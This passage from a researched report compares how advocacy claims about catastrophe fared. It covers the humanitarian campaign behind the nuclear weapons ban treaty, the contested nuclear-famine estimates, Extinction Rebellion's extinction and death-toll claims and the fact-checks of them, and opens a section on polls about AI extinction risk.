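The humanitarian claim drew its authority mainly from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had sent a doctor to Hiroshima in 1945. In *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*, a speech to diplomats in Geneva, ICRC president Kellenberger (2010) said that the organisation had just analysed its own and other agencies' capacity to help victims of nuclear weapons. It found that some countries could offer some help, but that there was little capacity and no realistic plan internationally. A nuclear explosion destroys the hospitals that the injured need, and radiation goes on killing people for years. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the death toll doubled or tripled in the five years after the bombings.

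The ICRC later said more precisely that no feasible international means existed to help a substantial share of survivors immediately after a detonation while also protecting the people sent to help them. A separate study of United Nations agencies reached the same conclusion. Opponents would have found this hard to contest because the organisations that would have to provide the help were describing their own limits.

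Governments had other reasons for taking up the claim. In February 2010, Norway's foreign minister argued in *Disarmament* (Støre, 2010) that the treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) had succeeded because negotiators looked at what the weapons did to people as well as what armies intended them to do. Norwegian tests and evidence from the 2006 war in Lebanon showed that cluster munitions failed at least ten times as often as their makers claimed. Neither negotiation gave the least willing states a veto, and Støre thought that countries could also outlaw nuclear weapons without consensus.

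He also described the logic of deterrence, which holds that a more destructive weapon deters more. Defenders of nuclear weapons can therefore turn a warning of extinction into an argument for keeping them. Norway instead invited governments to discuss detonations "whatever their cause", according to *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* (2023), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Delegates didn't have to agree on who might start a war, how likely one was, whether deterrence had kept the peace, or whether smoke would darken the sky. Kellenberger likewise appealed to states to prevent any further use of nuclear weapons, whatever they thought about the legality of using them. The International Court of Justice had left that question partly open in 1996.

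The claim avoids these disputes, but a government that trusts deterrence can accept it fully and still conclude that it needs its own weapons to prevent such an explosion. The claim is about the effects of a detonation, while the nuclear powers and their critics mainly disagree about how to prevent one.

The campaign still made the larger claim about extinction. Kellenberger told the same audience that nuclear weapons could threaten the survival of the human species. But campaigners now put humanitarian consequences first and based most of their argument on them.

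### From Oslo to the treaty

In May 2010 the parties to the NPT, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, expressed "deep concern" about the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. The ICRC later quoted this wording. Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference on those consequences. Each host government summarised its conference in its own name, in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the Nayarit Conference's *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) and Austria's *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014).

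| Conference | States present | The chair's conclusion about helping victims |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, March 2013 | 127 | It is unlikely that any state or international body could respond adequately, and it might not be possible to build the capacity |
| Nayarit, February 2014 | 146 | It is "a fact" that none has the capacity, and it would not be possible to build it |
| Vienna, December 2014 | 158 | None could respond adequately to a detonation in a populated area, and the capacity is unlikely ever to exist, though preparation may reduce the harm |

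The claim that no adequate humanitarian response to a nuclear detonation is possible became much firmer between Oslo and Nayarit, though the Mexican chair gave no new evidence for the change. Campaigners were already making the firmer claim at Oslo, where ICAN's co-chair Akira Kawasaki said it was clear that no "meaningful" humanitarian response was possible, in a statement printed in Peace and Health Blog's *Nuclear preparedness?* (2013). Fihn and Acheson, in *Moving towards a ban on nuclear weapons*, left out the word "unlikely" when they reported the Norwegian minister's conclusion. The Austrian chair restored some caution by limiting the claim to populated areas and admitting that preparation has some value. Even so, the claim depends on what counts as an adequate response, because a rescue effort that saved a tenth of the injured would fail by most standards but still succeed for the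 people it saved.

The conferences also moved from presenting facts to calls for a ban. The Mexican chair called for a legally binding instrument, arguing that countries have usually outlawed weapons before eliminating them. In Vienna, 44 states called for a ban and Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap", according to *Austria pledges to work for ban on nuclear weapons* (2014), a statement from the British campaign group Article 36. Other states endorsed the promise, which became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015. A number of delegations in Vienna instead preferred to proceed step by step, for example by banning the production of material for bombs, and wanted to take the security situation into account.

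At negotiations convened by the UN General Assembly in New York, 122 states voted on 7 July 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, according to a paper from Old Dominion University. The other 69 member states, including all nine with nuclear weapons, did not vote.

The treaty forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and obliges them to help victims and clean up contaminated land. Its preamble, reprinted in the ICRC booklet *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, includes the Red Cross argument that nobody can adequately address the consequences of nuclear weapons. The same sentence mentions "grave implications for human survival". Evans, in *Questioning the Status of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, finds that the text also reflects states' security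 interests, so the humanitarian argument did not entirely displace the older one. In October the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave ICAN the Peace Prize for drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences and for its work towards the treaty.

### A billion people at risk

The chairs at all three conferences said that the effects of a detonation would not stop at national borders. This gave a country in Africa or Latin America a reason to treat other countries' weapons as its own problem. But a single bomb dropped on a city would do most of its physical damage in that country. To show that distant countries would suffer badly, campaigners needed a claim about nuclear war, which IPPNW supplied.

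In *Nuclear Famine* (2012), the American physician Ira Helfand considered a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. The fires would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, which would cool the world and reduce harvests. Helfand concluded that a billion people would be at risk of starvation, counting the roughly 900 million who were already undernourished and several hundred million others who depended on imported food. In a second edition the following year, he raised the figure to two billion for the same war, mainly because new research predicted large losses of Chinese wheat, which put China's 1.3 billion people at risk as well.

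A count of people at risk is easily mistaken for a forecast of deaths. In his foreword to the ICRC's booklet, Kellenberger's successor Peter Maurer describes a war with 100 weapons and a famine in which, by one estimate, more than a billion people "would perish". That estimate was probably IPPNW's, and if so, Maurer counted everyone at risk as a death.

Xia and colleagues published the most detailed estimates in *Nature Food* in 2022. They combined climate simulations with models of crops, livestock and fisheries to calculate how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year. They assumed that countries stop trading food and that each distributes what it has to keep as many people alive as possible. The table shows three of their six main scenarios.

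| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

For the war that IPPNW had described, shown in the first row, the new estimate is about a quarter of IPPNW's first figure and an eighth of its second. The two methods measure different things, so Xia and colleagues did not exactly refute Helfand. But the figure of two billion now corresponds to a different war, with two and a half times as many weapons, each nearly seven times as powerful. A campaigner who cites the number without specifying the war can be wrong by a factor of eight. Still, in the smallest of these wars, hunger threatens more than nine times as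 many people as the explosions kill.

### How much soot?

All these estimates start from an assumed amount of soot. Researchers obtain it by multiplying a chain of factors:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

The last factor matters most for the climate. The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* explains that soot that gets above the weather can stay there for years, while rain soon washes out the rest. Errors in the five factors also multiply. If each factor could be half or double the best guess, the result could be up to 32 times too high or too low.

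Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a city fire in detail for a 2018 study of the same regional war. They found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had chosen an area with too little to burn and stopped the fire simulation too soon. Readers could suspect either side's motives, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock has long campaigned against them. In 2020 a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the climate effects depended heavily on how much fuel the city contained. The effects were slight and brief with little fuel, but serious and years long with a lot of it. This suggests that both teams may be right about the kind of fire they assumed.

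Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee considered four scenarios, from a single detonation to large exchanges, and traced their effects from fuel and fires through smoke and climate to ecosystems and society, but left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage and recommended that research teams compare their models systematically. According to a trade-press report, Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the "realm of possible outcomes". The assessment supports neither side in the soot dispute, but it is a reason not to quote any single famine figure as settled.

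The United Nations is preparing its own study. Scientific advisers to the ban treaty recommended one in 2023, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025), and the General Assembly set up a panel of 21 experts in December 2024. The panel must report in 2027 on effects from the local to the planetary scale, including effects on health, farming and the world economy, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. After its first meeting, Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters he hoped to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. None of the famine estimates above supports that. Critics will be able to quote him if the panel reports anything alarming, and his remark shows how readily people in the humanitarian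 campaign still return to claims about extinction.

Soot in the stratosphere damages the ozone layer, which lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. That is far fewer than the estimated deaths from famine, but it may interest those three governments because their countries would not have fought in the war. The study does not help settle the dispute about soot, because it takes its figures of 5 and 150 million tonnes from earlier simulations.

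The claim that the Red Cross could not treat the survivors of a single nuclear bomb would hold even if city fires produced no soot.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

ICAN did not expect the nuclear-armed states to sign at once. In *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons* (Just Security, 2017), ICAN campaigners explain that they wanted to change how people saw nuclear weapons, from status symbols to outdated machines, and to make pariahs of the governments that keep them. They had some reason to think this could work, since Støre reported in 2010 that the market for cluster munitions had practically collapsed even though large producers had stayed out of the treaty banning them.

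Nuclear weapons are harder to campaign against than cluster munitions. Most buyers could do without cluster munitions, which were unreliable as well as cruel, and a manufacturer that loses customers makes something else. The nine nuclear-armed states make or control their own weapons and believe that their survival may depend on them, and nobody has shown these governments that the weapons don't work.

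The treaty came into force in January 2021 and held its first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then it had 75 parties and another 26 states had signed without ratifying, compared with the 122 that had voted for it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. ICAN's leader, Melissa Parke, argued that the conference had influenced them anyway. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had extended its compensation law for test victims. The timing at most suggests a connection, and both measures concern past explosions. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

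The treaty has had little visible effect on nuclear arsenals. The global total fell from almost 15,000 weapons in 2017 to a little over 12,000 now, but mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. New START, the last agreement limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports a warning from the president of the General Assembly that no binding limits remain, for the first time since 1972, and that the global arsenal will probably grow.

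The campaign has not achieved disarmament, but in 2010 it set out to get a ban treaty, with or without the nuclear powers, and it succeeded in seven years with a small staff. The movement of the 1980s put far more people on the streets but never obtained the freeze it asked for.

### Claim, forum or coalition?

The claim cannot explain the treaty on its own, because it is decades older than the negotiations, which began in 2017. The ICRC publicly hoped for a ban on nuclear weapons in September 1945, and in 1950 it told governments that the effects of atomic bombs would prevent anyone from reaching and treating the wounded.

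The forum explains much more. NPT review conferences work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block an agreement. The 2017 conference decided by vote, and 122 states were enough to adopt the treaty. The voting rule also helps explain why the nuclear powers stayed away, since they would have lost every important vote and lent the result some legitimacy by attending. A campaign that chooses a forum without a veto gets a text it likes but loses most of its influence over the states that would have used the veto.

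ICAN built its coalition with staff in Geneva, paid for by a Norwegian government grant, and with diplomats and campaigners who already knew each other from the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Support was weakest among the states that would have had to give up the most. Norway, a member of NATO, had started the conferences, and its foreign minister had chaired the first one. The evidence about what happens to a bombed city was unchanged in 2017, but Norway had a new government by then and joined most of its allies in boycotting the negotiations.

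The humanitarian claim probably had its largest effect on who could speak with authority. The experts on deterrence are strategists, most of whom work in or for countries with nuclear weapons or their allies. Doctors, aid workers and survivors know more about burns, radiation sickness and ambulances, and a Mexican or Austrian diplomat can run a meeting on those subjects. Brian Martin had complained in 1984 that warnings of extinction led activists to appeal to the leaders of the superpowers, whereas ICAN appealed to everyone else and offered them something they could do themselves.

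It is impossible to say whether a warning of extinction could have worked as well in the same forum, because nobody tried leading with one, and the humanitarian claim never appeared entirely without such a warning. The episode does show that agreement on the facts can achieve little by itself. The five largest nuclear powers accepted in writing that any use of the weapons would be a humanitarian catastrophe, but seven years later they boycotted the treaty.

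## What did Extinction Rebellion gain and lose by naming extinction?

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain in 2018, put extinction, the largest possible claim, in its name a year after ICAN won its treaty by talking about a single bomb. The group uses peaceful civil disobedience to press governments to act on climate change and the loss of wildlife. According to *Large-scale disruptive activism strengthened environmental attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024), its London protests in April 2019 were the first attempt by environmental campaigners to disrupt a Western capital on a large scale for a prolonged period. Hundreds of local groups formed around the world.

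### Whose extinction?

In Extinction Rebellion's messages, "extinction" could mean the loss of other species or the end of humanity. The group's three demands mention only the loss of wildlife. They ask the government to declare a climate and ecological emergency, to halt biodiversity loss and cut greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by 2025, and to follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly. *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020), the group's reply to critics, warns of a sixth mass extinction of species, but its prediction for people, "societal collapse and mass loss of life", is a claim about mass casualties. Yet the group recruited members with a talk called "Heading for Extinction (and what to do about it)", which invited listeners to think of their own extinction.

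Evidence that other species are going extinct is poor evidence that humans will. Clearing a forest for farmland, for example, can wipe out species while feeding more people.

The double meaning did make the group easier to support. Zac Goldsmith's *Zac joins Nick Ferrari on LBC to talk Extinction Rebellion* (2019) records that Goldsmith, then an environment minister, had mixed views of the group but backed its cause. He said that 60 percent of land animals had gone in 45 years and that a million species faced extinction. Someone can accept both figures without thinking that humans will die out. (The 60 percent probably comes from the Living Planet Index, which tracks the average decline in monitored animal populations, not the share of all animals lost.)

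Much of the public accepted the claim about humans too. In *Guest post*, an article for Carbon Brief, Barasi (2019) reports a ComRes poll taken just after the April protests. 54 percent of respondents agreed that climate change "threatens our extinction as a species", and 25 percent disagreed. Only 39 percent agreed with a milder statement, that climate change does not threaten our extinction but needs to be tackled. Barasi found the preference for the stronger statement striking. But the milder one denied any risk of extinction, so people who thought the risk small but real had reason to reject it. The poll offered no statement about mass deaths, so it can't show whether people find that claim more believable than extinction.

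### A talk for one listener in a hundred

Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, wrote the first version of its recruitment talk in early 2018. *Heading for Extinction* (2023) compares four versions of the talk and draws on interviews with their editors, whom the researcher knew through involvement in the group. Hallam's strategy was to fill the prisons. He expected that the state would overreact and that the sight of people suffering for a cause would bring in many more who had stayed at home. He estimated that this would take 1,000 people in Britain willing to go to prison, and that 300 meetings would find them, at three or four people per meeting.

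Hallam used the extinction claim to pick out those few. He told audiences that people who hear there is "a bit of a problem" will go on a march, but that if they hear "we're going to go extinct", 99 percent might run the other way and 1 percent might do something dramatic. He deliberately ignored the advice of climate communication experts not to frighten people. His reasoning is hard to test with an opinion poll, because a message that repels most of an audience could still do what he wanted.

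Hallam also claimed certainty in the first talk. He showed a graph of shrinking Arctic sea ice and said the ice would be gone in 2022, although leading scientists said 2030 or 2050. He told the audience they could see this for themselves because it was a basic physical system, but the Arctic still had ice throughout 2022.

Other members soon rewrote the talk. In the autumn 2018 version, the author kept the frightening message but admitted uncertainty and cited scientists by name, partly for fear of being accused of alarmism. In 2019, as the group grew quickly, a new team stuck closely to the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. One editor thought the consensus "sufficiently scary on its own". A shorter version for online meetings in 2020 left out most of the science and directed anger at governments and companies.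 Hallam, who had by then parted ways with the group, complained in 2021 that middle-class liberals had removed the truth from the talks to avoid upsetting people.

Many of the people who joined in Britain were new to climate protests, and many came through the talk. This is the best evidence that the extinction claim helped the group, but it is weak. About half of each talk was about how to bring about change, and nobody gave similar audiences a talk about mass deaths for comparison. The group also kept growing after its speakers adopted the IPCC's position.

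### Six billion deaths

The claim that caused the group the most trouble predicted mass deaths short of extinction. In August 2019 Hallam told the BBC programme *HARDtalk* that 6 billion people would die this century from slaughter and starvation, adding, "that's what the science predicts". Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that would be about 75 million deaths a year, more than now occur each year from all causes.

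The group later traced the number to the Guardian, which had quoted Johan Rockström, a leading climate scientist, as saying that it was hard to see how a world 4 degrees warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". After Hallam's interview, Rockström told the newspaper that its journalist had misheard him and that he had said "eight billion people or maybe even half of that". The corrected quote suggests that such a world might support 4 billion people. This is still one expert's judgement about how many people the Earth could support, with no date or death toll.

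The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked four scientists about the claim for *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam*. Three rejected it. Ken Caldeira knew of no analysis in good peer-reviewed journals that found a substantial chance of 6 billion people starving. Patrick Brown explained that people often misread harvest forecasts. A projected 10 percent cut in yields from warming usually means 10 percent below what they would otherwise have been, not below today's. Better technology has raised yields by 100 to 200 percent while the climate has warmed, and farmers can also plant more land.

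Amber Kerr, who studies sustainable farming, accepted that climate change would probably reduce food security in many places, especially in the tropics. But even with bad harvests, inequality and political instability, she found it hard to see how the death toll could exceed tens of millions or, at most, the low hundreds of millions. She thought a toll of tens of millions "gravely alarming" and saw no need to exaggerate it.

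The fourth scientist, Peter Kalmus, declined to rate the claim. He agreed that science does not predict 6 billion deaths, but he did not think anyone could confidently rule them out, since climate change might lead to wars, even nuclear ones. Kerr had excluded war from her estimate, so the two were partly answering different questions. Kalmus's point fairly defends a warning that so many deaths could happen, but Hallam had predicted that they would.

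| Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, 2019 | 6 billion deaths this century | Misquoted remark by Rockström |
| Rockström, corrected | Perhaps 4 billion people supported at 4°C | Expert judgement |
| Kerr | Tens of millions of deaths, at most the low hundreds of millions | Expert judgement about food |
| World Health Organization | 250,000 extra deaths a year, 2030 to 2050 | Heat, diarrhoea, malaria and child malnutrition |

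The World Health Organization's figure, which UnHerd contrasted with Hallam's, comes to about 5 million deaths over twenty years. It covers only a few causes and stops in 2050, so the true toll could be much higher. A campaigner could still have used it to defend a warning of millions of deaths.

### The BBC interview

On 9 October 2019 the BBC's Andrew Neil pressed Extinction Rebellion spokeswoman Zion Lights on whether billions of people would die. *Testing XR's claims*, a University of Bath blog post that describes Neil as having the better of the exchange, reports that he said the IPCC had no evidence for this and that the group was frightening children. Lights could not defend the figure, and the interview spread widely online. She later left the group and went to work for Environmental Progress, which campaigns for nuclear power.

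Neil was hard to answer because he agreed that climate change was a serious problem, and activists were used to arguing with people who denied it. He pressed the group to defend its own numbers and its demand for net zero by 2025. When he asked how Britain could replace its gas boilers by then, Lights replied that people had reached the Moon before they had the internet. The interview would probably have gone badly even if nobody had mentioned billions of deaths.

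The group's speakers had begun following the IPCC that year, but Lights still had to answer for a founder's remark on television. A year later, Extinction Rebellion complained that critics were still using the 6 billion figure to undermine its credibility. It replied that the prospect was horrifying whether one billion or six billion people died. That may be true, but the group's first demand was for the government to "tell the truth", so it could hardly dismiss a difference of 5 billion deaths as minor.

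### New numbers

Hallam went on using death tolls. In a 2023 interview he said that a billion deaths were "effectively locked in". The climate writer Lynas (2023) disputed this, and noted that the interviewer had declined to discuss the science and so had no good answer when Hallam asked him why he wasn't acting on it. Such a number appeals to campaigners because almost any protest looks reasonable if a billion people are about to die, but the appeal lasts only until somebody checks the number.

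In March 2026 Hallam launched a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. He says British insurers calculated that 3 degrees of warming could kill 4 billion people, and that 2 degrees could kill 2 billion. In *4BD Launch Event*, Simmens (2026) told fellow campaigners about the campaign and praised Hallam's courage, but was "not a big fan" of such claims. *Fact-Check* (2026), by the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay on climatetippingpoints.info, traces the figures to a sample table for a risk dashboard, in a report by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. The table is labelled illustrative and "not a prediction or central scenario", and a co-author of the report confirmed to Armstrong McKay that it was not based on any scientific analysis of deaths.

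Hallam also says that a court accepted the 4 billion deaths as an "agreed fact" in a trial of climate activists, which in an English trial means only that neither side disputed it. The numbers were easy to mistake for a forecast, since The Guardian had reported them without the warning label. Armstrong McKay thinks that presenting them as one could encourage scepticism or fatalism. He still considers the case for urgent action sound, because climate change is already killing people and every fraction of a degree of warming avoided could ultimately save many millions of lives.

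### "Deep Adaptation"

Other activists had already objected to claims that disaster was certain. In 2018 Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership in Britain, published *Deep Adaptation*, a paper that many members of Extinction Rebellion read. He concluded that social collapse was inevitable, catastrophe probable and human extinction possible. Two years later three younger climate activists, Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, published a critique on the website openDemocracy. They argued that Bendell had misread the research on Arctic ice and methane, that science did not show that collapse was inevitable, and that believing it was inevitable would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

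They objected mainly to the word "inevitable", which Bendell had applied to collapse. He had called extinction only possible, which leaves people a reason to act, but nobody can prevent an inevitable collapse. Hallam's phrase "locked in" has the same weakness. He could accept that because he thought people made sacrifices out of duty, whatever the odds, but a campaign for net zero needs its audience to believe that cutting emissions will make a difference.

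### Should scientists study the worst cases?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that scientists had neglected the question of whether climate change could end humanity, which is separate from whether Hallam's numbers were right. Its co-authors included Rockström and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, another scientist whose warnings Extinction Rebellion had quoted. The paper did not estimate the probability of extinction, but it called for research on how warming might lead to it and for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change.

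Kemp and colleagues begin with uncertainty about the warming itself. They put the world on course for 2.1 to 3.9 degrees by 2100. Even if emissions were known exactly, the climate might respond more strongly than expected. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3 degrees, but there is an 18 percent chance that the warming would exceed 4.5. Yet warming of 3 degrees or more gets less coverage in IPCC reports than its likelihood warrants. Kemp and colleagues blame the focus on international targets of 1.5 and 2 degrees, and a scientific culture that avoids sounding alarmist.

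They then give four ways in which warming could contribute to a global catastrophe:

- It might exceed what societies can adapt to, as regional climate changes helped to bring down some earlier ones.
- It could set off other disasters, such as wars or epidemics.
- Several systems could fail together. In the four main maize-growing regions, the chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7 percent a year at 2 degrees to 86 percent at 4 degrees.
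- It could leave humanity unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

Most of this is evidence for mass deaths. Extinction would come through combinations of disasters that nobody has modelled, which is why Kemp and colleagues want them studied. They also say that knowing the worst can compel action, and their example is that nuclear winter galvanised the public in 1983. That example is weaker than it looks, because the largest protests came before the public had heard of nuclear winter.

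Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that scientists had neglected them. Roughly half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts refer to the highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible. In a more realistic high scenario, warming reaches 2.1 to 3.5 degrees by 2100 and costs between 2 and 15 percent of global output, but people in most countries still become much richer. Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear of catastrophe can lead to cruel policies, as when exaggerated forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

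In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that a high-emission scenario is not the same thing as a study of catastrophe. Moderate warming could be disastrous if societies were fragile or responded badly. They described five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the climate, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, then the chance that all five do is

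0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

which leaves a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. This shows how small risks add up, but the 1 percent for each layer is an assumption, and the sum treats a failure in any one layer as enough. High emissions alone would kill few people if the climate responded weakly. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers are not really independent, as if that made matters worse. In this particular sum it would usually help, because failures that tend to happen together leave more cases in which nothing fails at all. Dependence is bad news only if catastrophe takes several failures at once.

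They correctly reply that counting scenarios cannot show how well scientists understand famine or war. Burgess and colleagues are also right that a projection for an unlikely level of emissions should not be treated as a forecast. A campaigner can cite this exchange as a respectable source for saying that extinction deserves study, but not for saying that we are heading for it.

### What changed public opinion?

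Concern about the environment rose sharply in Britain around the April 2019 protests. The polling company YouGov regularly asks people to name the three most important issues facing the country.

| When | Percentage naming the environment |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 9 |
| Early 2019, before the protests | 17 |
| 29–30 April 2019 | 24 |
| Early June 2019 | 27 |
| November 2021, during the UN climate summit in Glasgow | 40 |

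Concern had almost doubled before the protests began. During the protests, the BBC broadcast a major climate documentary by David Attenborough, and Greta Thunberg, the Swedish school striker, visited London. The polls cannot show how much each event contributed to the rise. But the rise lasted, unlike the one after the floods of early 2014, when concern reached 23 percent and then halved within two weeks.

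There is also no sign that the argument over billions of deaths reduced concern about the problem. The Independent's *Surge in public concern over environment and climate linked to rise in protest activity* reports that shortly after the general election of December 2019, two months after Neil's interview, a quarter of the public called the environment the top issue, the highest level since 1990. If the interview did harm, it probably harmed Extinction Rebellion rather than its cause.

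Extinction Rebellion was less popular than its cause. Prospect (2019) reported a YouGov poll in which most Britons opposed the spring protests and only 36 percent supported them. Yet in a Sky Data poll that Barasi cites, 60 percent approved of the 2025 net-zero target. Many had not accepted what it would involve, since only 28 percent in another Sky poll said they would significantly cut their flying or give it up.

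Kenward and Brick surveyed the same 832 people before, during and after the April protests, and ran an experiment with 1,441 people on the effects of news reports. They concluded that the protests strengthened environmental attitudes. But attitudes to activism became more polarised, partly because reports from different media moved people in different directions. The protests had minimal effect on whether people thought ordinary citizens could bring about change.

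None of this isolates the effect of the word "extinction", because people encountered it together with blocked roads, arrests and a pink boat at Oxford Circus. Just Stop Oil, another group that Hallam co-founded, offers a rough comparison. In April 2022 it blocked oil terminals with the much narrower demand that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each before, during and after most of the protests, and found no loss of support for climate policies. Extinction Rebellion was also protesting that month, so the results may also reflect its actions.

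*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects on UK public opinion* reports preliminary results from a broader test. Vandeweerdt's team collected mainstream news articles about disruptive environmental protests over two years and showed people a sample of 100. The effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mainly positive. These results make it likely that disruption can draw attention to climate change without an extinction claim. They don't show whether the claim helped in 2019, when it gave people a reason to accept disruption that most of the public disliked.

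### The Facebook trial

Extinction Rebellion later helped researchers test its messages directly. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. In the week before a local talk by the group, each user saw one of six versions of an advert inviting them to register their interest. The text either urged people to act, with words such as "don't stand by idly", or politely asked them to, and the picture showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people. The researchers counted clicks.

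LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase public engagement* (2026) reports that urging people worked better than asking them, and worked best with a picture of a flood. People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, so campaigns that choose their words by asking people what they like may choose less effective ones. The response was strongest in Birmingham and weakest in Cardiff, although Cardiff has the higher flood risk. Shreedhar suggests that people respond to a risk only if they know about it and connect it with climate change.

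She also says that asking nicely "backfires", which goes further than the trial's results. A polite advert attracted fewer clicks than an urgent one, but the trial does not show that it put people off compared with no advert at all. She acknowledges in LSE's *Tell, don’t ask* (2026) that the researchers could not measure how many of those who clicked came to a talk.

The trial varied the tone and imagery of adverts for Extinction Rebellion's talks, but did not compare a warning of human extinction with a warning of mass deaths. The success of the flood pictures suggests that a visible, local danger can attract attention, but a flood could illustrate either warning. The same method could compare the two directly. However, clicks would mostly measure mild interest among a large number of people, whereas Hallam had written the first talk to find the few who would go to prison.

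## Which claims about AI move the public in experiments?

A message about AI can worry people without making them willing to act, and people who say they would act often don't. Few studies measure concern, stated willingness to act and action together. Extinction claims can raise concern, but they rank last among tested messages for making people willing to act. There is much less evidence about what people do after seeing these messages.

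### Concern

In a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Such figures depend heavily on the question asked. The table compares that poll with two American figures from 2023 cited in the forum post *Effective AI Outreach*, an Australian figure from *Australians are concerned about AI risks* and a British one from Rethink Priorities (2024).

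| Country and year | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Extinction is moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| United States, 2023 (YouGov) | Somewhat or very likely to cause human extinction | 44% |
| United States, 2025 (YouGov) | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Australia | Extinction is at least moderately likely within 50 years | About 33% |
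| Britain, 2024 | Named AI, without prompting, among the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years | 9% |

Judging by YouGov's two figures, more Americans may now believe in the danger, but "destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "extinction". The British figure is so low partly because people had to think of AI themselves. Far more named climate change (58 percent), nuclear or similar weapons (42 percent) and pandemics (37 percent). Australians judged AI a more likely cause of extinction than a pandemic. The two countries may differ, but it seems many people accept the idea when a pollster raises it, though few think of it unprompted.

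People also agree easily when they don't have to give anything up. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Neither group had to rank the risk against other problems. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that studies how to mobilise the public on AI, people rated AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

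Most people who believe that AI might kill everyone don't seem troubled by it from day to day. In 2023, 72 percent of Americans worried about AI little or not at all. *Effective AI Outreach* treats this as an opportunity, arguing that anyone who thinks extinction is moderately likely ought to worry a lot, and will once somebody explains the danger. But the lack of worry may only show that people can say yes to a pollster without much conviction. Worry doesn't stop people from using AI either. In a British survey from April 2026, reported in King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, 41 percent were afraid of AI and 48 percent would rather avoid it, yet 43 percent expected to use it in future.

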